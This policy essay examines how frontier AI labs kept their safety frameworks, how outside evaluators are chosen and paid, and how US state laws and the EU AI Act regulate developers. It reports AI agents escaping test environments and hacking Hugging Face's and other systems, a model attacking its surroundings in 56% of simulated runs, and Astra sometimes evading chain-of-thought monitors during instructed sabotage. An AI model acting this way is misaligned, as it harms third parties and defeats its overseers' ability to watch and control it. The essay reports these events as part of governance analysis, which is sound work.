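OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. Under the 2023 framework, a model was Critical if it could find unknown flaws "across all software projects" and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened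 real-world critical systems". This revision made the threshold easier to reach, and so made the framework stricter on this point, although it loosened other parts.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Astra, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During development | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to "high"; safety work exempt | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for a Critical model | Paused work that missed new security rules; some training and testing continued |
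| Before release | Risk after safeguards must be "medium" or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Executives judged the safeguards sufficient |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, as often as an internal group decided | Outside testing where OpenAI thought it warranted and feasible | Outside companies tested the model and its safeguards |

OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. It had already paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After 7 August OpenAI also stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that much of this work was still on hold,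 as was the largest planned training run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI also had to pay for more monitoring, which it estimated would require about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. If a serious alert came in and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were supposed to pause the activity.

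Whether OpenAI complied with its rule on development depends on the word "specified". If it had settled on adequate standards when it announced the new controls, it could continue any work that met them. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the announcements describe the controls in general terms and the full report on the safeguards is internal. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update in time, but it already had a model that might be Critical while it was still working out part of what that level required.

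The 2023 rule on release would have been harder to satisfy. "Medium" risk in hacking meant roughly that a model made skilled attackers more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed. Astra might still have passed with its safeguards on. The 2023 framework allowed OpenAI to reduce risk by limiting a model to trusted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, reports that the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, while the version for approved security staff completed 92%.

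### Was the rating honest?

OpenAI could have made a case for a lower rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In Irregular's main test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. However, OpenAI's own experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It broke the operating system's security within 12 hours.

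A company looking for a way around its own rules could have cited those failures. Unlike the German banks that underreported their risks, OpenAI chose the rating that brought extra cost and delay. AISI's December report supports that choice. The institute concluded that results from its simulated company network were consistent with a Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost only $168. The rating had some commercial value, because customers could also see from it how capable the model was.

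It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past the model's refusals, although other safeguards could still block the answer. Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no serious way around it, but OpenAI found some using automated searches and then addressed them.

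Monitoring became less reliable in one respect. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI disclosed this and argued that Astra was also less likely to break safety rules. That may well be enough, but no outside body had to agree before the release. Even the White House learned of the delay because OpenAI told it voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

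### Anthropic's restrictions and delays

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's framework probably did not require this restraint, because after the February rewrite hacking ability alone would not trigger its remaining promises to delay.

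The danger was at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was better at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic gave up sales to most customers for about two months, until it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction was also good publicity, because claiming that a model is too powerful to sell is a very effective way to advertise it.

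Anthropic held back again on 30 November, pausing general release until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

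The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of something nobody has observed, so its small size matters more than the exact number.

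Even if the delay benefits the public only slightly, it could still be a significant setback for Anthropic, which loses the full six weeks while competitors are free to keep training. But Amodei had spent the autumn asking governments and other labs to slow down, and he would have been much less persuasive if his own company had not slowed down too. The delay is decent evidence that he meant what he said, but it may also help Anthropic politically.

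### Late safety reports

In 2023 OpenAI and Google promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety summary of the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In June it released o3-pro without a separate report, relying on the one for o3.

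Each company had an explanation that the wording of its promises allowed. In the framework it published the day after GPT-4.1's release, OpenAI promised information on test results for "major deployments", but set no deadline and did not define "major". People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before outsiders could read even a summary of Google's findings, though the late report does not show that Google skipped the tests. OpenAI did better with Astra, publishing a report on the day of release and adding a fuller account of its limitations six days later.

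### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI believes the safeguards it applied to customers' use at the time would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that its test environment was less well protected than its product. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools.

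This was a serious failure, but it may not have breached the framework. The 2025 version required safeguards against a model acting on its own before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI could argue that a test was not a deployment. If that is right, OpenAI followed its policy even though its agents broke into another company. A later simulation suggests the problem was not a freak accident, because GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

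Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, regulators could hold a company accountable for a product it had made fairly safe, but not for the more dangerous work of testing it.

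AISI had a similar incident, so commercial pressure is not the only possible cause. A company has more control over how quickly it reports an incident. When OpenAI publicly described its caution with Astra in August, it had not yet told the Australian government about the break-in there. It did not do so until a week after releasing the model.

### Scoring compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the public conduct of 16 companies with their eight White House commitments. The researchers divided each commitment into specific criteria and scored each company on what it had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

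These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and a detailed description of mediocre security can score well. The study also assesses the 2023 commitments, not the safety frameworks, and it came out before the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's score of 83% did not show whether its test environments would contain its agents.

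Scoring compliance with the frameworks themselves would be harder. An outsider can check whether a report appeared on time, but not whether a company "sufficiently" reduced a risk when the evidence is confidential. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures comes closer to a compliance audit.

### What conduct can show about capture

Compliance that put a lab at a disadvantage is evidence against the view that the labs' proposals were only a strategy. A company that wanted testing rules only to burden its rivals would have had little reason to delay its own best model. OpenAI also paid for monitoring that gave it no obvious advantage over a competitor without it.

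The evidence is weaker because the companies had other reasons to be careful. Another break-in could have driven away customers, brought lawsuits or led to a stricter law, so OpenAI needed better security whatever its framework required. By August 2026 its conduct was also not entirely voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. OpenAI maintains, however, that some of its practices go further than the law requires.

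The labs' shortfalls support the case for binding rules, since a deadline in a statute would have left Google less room to publish late. They are weaker evidence of capture, because a lab that cannot keep its promises under competitive pressure may sincerely want a law that holds everyone to the same promises. A lab might also break its promises because its engineers made mistakes, as they seem to have done in the agent incidents.

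Voluntary restraint can help a company weaken regulation if legislators conclude that the labs can be trusted to stop by themselves. A better test of a lab's motives is whether it wants the law to require what it has done voluntarily. Anthropic's record is mixed, because its draft bill gave the government less power to stop a model than its public framework did. OpenAI delayed Astra voluntarily, but by the autumn it had taken no position on whether a public body should be able to order such a delay.

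## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent the kind of underreporting found at German banks. That works only if the evaluators have no reason to underreport risks themselves.

An evaluator that a lab picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. A lab can also get a favorable report without anyone asking for leniency or lying. Suppose five honest firms use slightly different methods and would estimate the chance that a model evades its monitors at 2%, 4%, 5%, 7% and 12%. A lab that hires the first firm gets an honest report with less than half the middle estimate.

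Working without a fee doesn't fully solve the problem, because the evaluator still needs access that only the lab can give. The best evidence for this comes from METR, which in early 2026 assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) admits that the need for good relationships with companies affected both this design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which a less scrupulous evaluator would also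 face but might not mention.

### Paying for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which a government licenses private regulators and AI companies choose among them. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed such a market in 2019, and each later co-authored one of the 2023 papers. In the model, good tests may cost a regulator more than it can recover from the companies, so without government help regulators settle for bad ones. A flat government payment does not change this, because regulators receive it whether their tests are good or bad.

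Paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe companies also fails. Companies can see how good their regulator is, and if a good one deters them from taking risks, it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. Suppose good testing costs $1 million and the payment is $2 million. A good regulator that deters everyone loses $1 million under the bounty but makes $1 million under the alternative. A bad regulator that never notices the risks its clients take earns no bounty. It also earns nothing under the alternative, but only if the government discovers what it missed, so somebody still has to check the evaluators' work.

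### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that already required highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for some of the factories, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

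The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
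- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

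Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is a moderate improvement relative to how much factories typically differ from one another. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. This matters more than the better reports because it means factories changed their behaviour once the regulator could see what they were emitting. The regulator could also punish them, in serious cases by closing a factory.

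The trial gives strong evidence for the package as a whole but does not show how much each part contributed. No group of factories had randomly assigned auditors without back-checks, or central payment without random assignment. The higher fee may also have helped, since auditors who are paid too little to do the work have a reason to invent the numbers. Pay for accuracy was added later, but all the auditors under the new system got it at the same time, so experience could explain any further improvement. The researchers could largely rule out the possibility that the new system simply used more honest people, because some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one.

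In terms of Bova and colleagues' model, the lottery and the central pool removed the auditors' reason to please a factory, and the back-checks gave them a reason to be careful. A government that adopted the lottery and the pool without back-checks might get independent evaluators who do careless work.

### What may not transfer to AI

An auditor in Gujarat measured a known pollutant against a legal limit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could verify. She worries that talk of auditing is premature. A back-check can show that an evaluator misreported a test result, but it is much less useful when two competent evaluators disagree about what the same result means.

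Qualified evaluators are also scarce. If a lottery has only three or four organisations to draw from, and one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, it is close to a fixed appointment. Labs also have good reasons to care who sees their models. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but an evaluator that sees several labs' secrets is an attractive target, and a lottery that rotated evaluators would spread those secrets more widely.

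The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over either. Gujarat's old system was largely corrupt, so there was a lot to fix. METR and the other non-profits have published findings the labs would have preferred not to see. For example, METR employees found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. Better incentives may therefore improve AI evaluation less, at least while the evaluators are mostly mission-driven non-profits. Incentives would matter more if auditing became an ordinary business.

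### The recommendations of "Frontier AI Auditing"

In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues try to design such an auditing business before bad practices become established. They describe four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far to trust a clean report. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. At the second, which is the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation instead of one model. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

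Several recommendations besides the cooling-off periods concern auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would choose their own measurements instead of confirming the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

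Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors. Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could punish bad auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. This would partly serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat, but its effect would depend on how often the non-profit repeated an auditor's tests instead of just reading the paperwork.

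The proposal is less definite about who should pay auditors. It devotes an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay and the alternatives, and calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The closest equivalent to the Gujarat system would be for a public body to pay auditors from a levy on all frontier labs. Insurers could also pay, since they would lose money if an auditor missed a danger. But an insurer's losses are limited to what its policies cover, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that.

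Eleven of the 48 authors worked at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or AVERI, which do evaluations or promote auditing. They had a professional interest in more auditing, and accreditation could shut out new evaluators just as licensing could shut out new labs. The 2023 objection therefore applies here too, but less strongly, mainly because disclosure rules, cooling-off periods and an overseer would all burden the evaluators.

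### The agreements of late 2026

In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff members have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

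The comparison with bank examiners is generous, because an examiner works for the government and a bank can't make one leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the labs and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties and works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges is right about authority, but "no" is too strong if a check can include telling the public something that Anthropic would rather play down.

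Money is a smaller problem in METR's case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it doesn't need the labs' fees.

Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Under its own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a joint programme of this size gives it a good reason to keep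 Anthropic happy.

OpenAI chose four assessors for pilots in November, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out. It can redact confidential information and request delays before publication. The terms vary:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public.
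- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed scope.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

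Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but the public might never learn what it was.

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says plainly that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The clearest set of terms is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

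| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | New system in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its individual staff | A lottery |
| Who pays | No fee for the autumn assessment; free use of models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | A central pool |
| Who publishes | METR, after redactions in set categories | Transluce, after redactions, and nothing on unreleased models | Auditors report to the regulator |
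| Who can end it | Anthropic | Ends after six weeks; a follow-up depends on both sides | The regulator |

Transluce will also say which access it asked for and didn't get. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management but still within OpenAI's structure, will receive its full findings. The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most serious restriction in the table. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems included an unreleased model, and a finding about such a model would now reach the committee but not the public.

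### One unfavourable finding, three routes

METR's work at Anthropic shows how a finding reaches the public when the lab selects the evaluator. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

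In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this unwelcome conclusion even though Anthropic could end METR's access.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could list what was missing, but readers had to take its judgement largely on trust. METR's finding also did not oblige anyone to act. Anthropic made a statement to investors about its research threshold five days later, but nothing shows that METR's review prompted it.

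The FRONTIER Act would set standards for who may evaluate, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Suppose a law requires labs to hire licensed evaluators but lets each lab choose and pay its own. Suppose it also requires the evaluator to send its finding and the redacted evidence to a public authority. Officials can then check the 1.97 figure and ask why the lab told the public something else.

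Whether an evaluator reports a damaging finding depends on whether it would lose more money by reporting it or by hiding it. In an invented example, the lab's contract is worth $4 million a year and the evaluator's other clients bring in $12 million. A harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the contract, an average loss of $2 million. If the evaluator hides the finding and the overseer discovers this, it loses its licence and all $16 million. Hiding the finding therefore loses $0.8 million on average if the chance of discovery is 5%, and $3.2 million if it is 20%. The two options break even at 12.5%, so the licence encourages honesty only if the overseer repeats enough of the evaluator's work to raise the chance of discovery above that.

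Under central assignment, a public body draws the evaluator from a list and pays it from a levy on the labs. The evaluator no longer risks losing the contract over a harsh report, so even a small chance of discovery outweighs the benefit of burying a finding. The lab can object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or poor security. It can also argue for redactions in the public version, but the public body gets the full text and can have a second team repeat the analysis. Anthropic's published ideas included random assignment, although Anthropic chose METR as its own evaluator.

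Assigning evaluators by lottery would have drawbacks too. METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic, which encouraged staff to treat the evaluators like colleagues. Employees might say less to a stranger sent by the government, so the public body would need legal powers to demand documents and answers. The lottery also wouldn't remove social ties between labs and evaluators, because the field is small and draws its people from the same places. And labs that could no longer choose their evaluators would have a strong incentive to influence who qualified for the draw.

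## Who is covered, who sets the standards and how they change

An outside evaluator needs a standard to check a lab against, and a law that covers the lab. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 handle both in nearly the same way. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common model. "Common model" is more accurate for which companies the laws cover.

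### Which developers a law covers

The table compares the three laws with the EU's AI Act. It draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the European Commission's *Article 51*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
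|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Over $500m | Over $500m | Over $500m | No test |
| Main duties | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
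| Who can change the thresholds | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | European Commission |

The July 2023 paper's example threshold of 10^26 operations is now law in three states. A developer above that threshold but below the revenue limit only has to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The revenue limit counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the fuller duties by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities.

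The revenue test protects well against entry-barrier capture, because the expensive duties fall only on firms that can pay for them. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would have only the light duties, however capable its models were.

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on compute and has no revenue test. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as one of the most advanced unless its developer shows otherwise. The law can also cover a model below that figure if its impact is equivalent. The European Commission estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were building such models.

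That number grows as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run at the threshold cost €40 million in 2025 and the price halves every two years. Four invented firms have fixed budgets of €400 million, €60 million, €25 million and €12 million for their largest training run. Only the first has revenue above €500 million.

| Year | Cost of a run at the threshold | Firms covered by compute alone | Firms covered if revenue must also exceed €500m |
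|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €40m | 2 | 1 |
| 2027 | €20m | 3 | 1 |
| 2029 | €10m | 4 | 1 |

By 2029 the law covers a firm with less than a thirtieth of the leader's budget. Something similar was already happening in April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

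Better training methods cause the opposite problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by three-quarters in a year, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^25 and no longer reaches the American threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example from September 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. So a fixed threshold can cover too many firms and still miss a dangerous model.

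Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company near the threshold would have a reason to count in whatever way keeps it below, and regulators would have to spend time checking its count.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, even one with no revenue. This approach would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a stolen training method or a saboteur on the staff. American law treats banks and insurers similarly, whereas drug law starts from the individual product. Regulating the company also avoids one difficulty with an FDA for AI, because nobody has to decide when an update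 becomes a new model. The company could report its findings at regular intervals.

A company might divide its spending among several legal entities to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They concede that they have no good answer to what happens if much smaller firms can build dangerous models. An agency that supervises the same five or ten companies for years will also get to know their staff very well, and Kwak expected regulators to adopt an industry's views under those conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss this problem.

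The state laws use compute and revenue to determine who is covered, but many of the duties concern the whole company, including how it uses its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this kind of hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Duties that a lab writes for itself

All three state laws require a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased models and its use of outside assessors. The laws set no minimum for any of these.

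Suppose one lab writes that it will not release a model until an outside team has confirmed that the safeguards work, and another writes that it will consider outside advice where appropriate. Both have complied with the law so far. If both then release a model without an outside check, only the first has broken the law.

A lab therefore decides what its own legal duty is, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. It can change the promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February 2026, which made its promise to delay depend on competitors, requires an explanation but nobody's consent. The yearly audit in Illinois doesn't solve this, because the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a lab with a weak framework could still get a clean report. The lab also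 chooses and pays the auditor, and even the state's copy of the audit report may contain redactions.

The California legislature's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's findings are almost identical. These findings are probably the best documentary evidence that a lab practice became a legal requirement. This fits information capture in the loose sense, since legislators started from the labs' practice. It falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the public gained an enforceable duty on developers where there had been none.

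The main argument for this approach is speed. Anthropic's framework reached its ninth version in under three years, while the Basel Committee took 16 years to replace its first rules on bank capital. A lab that discovers a new danger can add a test the same week, without waiting for a legislature. A law that specified tests in 2023 would also have been directing effort to the wrong places by 2026. But a lab can weaken its framework as quickly as it can strengthen it, and the laws treat both changes alike.

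The fines are small as well. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market. These powers are much better protection against corrosive capture. The fines could be harsh on small firms, though, because the €15 million figure exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with less than €500 million, and is 30% for one with €50 million. The Commission can impose less, but a small developer has to trust it to do so.

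The EU's code of practice is a compromise between a lab's own rules and an agency's. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups, and a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The company still writes its own framework, but the code specifies much of what has to be in it. For example, a company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. It can choose who fills these four roles but can't omit any of them, and it must give those people enough money, staff and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties from their wording, context and purpose, and adds a checklist. The disadvantage is that the process is slow. This guidance covers a single commitment and appeared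 in October 2026, more than a year after the code.

An agency or a body with members from many groups could go further and write the standards itself. None of the three states has clearly given an agency the power to decide how safe a model must be before release. Their laws instead require a lab to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The standards organisation that the three frontier labs have been setting up could supply some of those practices. If so, the labs would be writing both their own frameworks and the outside standards that the frameworks refer to. A public standards body would be slower and would need expert staff, but its members could include smaller developers and consumer groups, who could object to a requirement before it became the norm.

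### Giving outsiders a formal role

In 1991 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture that they called tripartism. They thought regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than by fighting. But cooperation grows out of repeated dealings and trust, and so does capture. Their solution was to bring in a public-interest group as a third party, with three rights:

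- to see all the information that the regulator sees;
- to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company;
- to sue or prosecute under the law, just as the regulator can.

A company that wanted lenient treatment would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. If it succeeded, other groups could expose the arrangement and compete for the role. Tripartism is mainly a defence against corrosive capture, but a group could also object to a rule that served only to keep newcomers out.

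In frontier AI, such a group might read an unredacted audit report and go to court if the state ignored it. The three state laws give no group these powers, and only the attorney general can sue a lab for breaking its framework. SB 53 does reserve seats for outsiders, but they are on a consortium that plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Its 14 members are to include three labour representatives and three from groups such as consumer advocates. The consortium needs separate funding before it can start, and it dissolves once it has delivered its report.

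Tripartism has drawbacks in this field. Each additional person who reads a lab's secrets could leak them, so members of the group would need security checks. A group could also block reasonable compromises to please its donors. The organisations that know most about frontier models share staff and friends with the labs, so including one of them might add little independence. A trade union or consumer group would be more independent, but it would need money to hire people who could follow the technical arguments.

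Public money for expertise helps regulators in the same way, and is meant mainly to counter information capture. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained its new powers. New York and Illinois charge large developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering their laws. The labs can't withhold this money from an official they dislike, and they don't renegotiate the agency's targets every five years as drug companies do.

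The effect on smaller firms depends on how the states calculate each company's share, which the laws don't specify. If five companies split a $10 million budget equally, each pays $2 million. That is 0.33% of revenue for a company with $600 million, and 0.002% for one with $100 billion. If shares were proportional to revenue, every company would pay the same percentage.

None of the three laws has its own cooling-off period, although general ethics rules restrict some state officials who leave for industry. Longer cooling-off periods would make a future job at a lab less tempting, but they would also make government work less attractive to people with scarce skills. A ban on hiring from the labs would deprive government of more of those skills. Even a one-year wait would have prevented Jade Leung from moving from OpenAI to AISI when she did.

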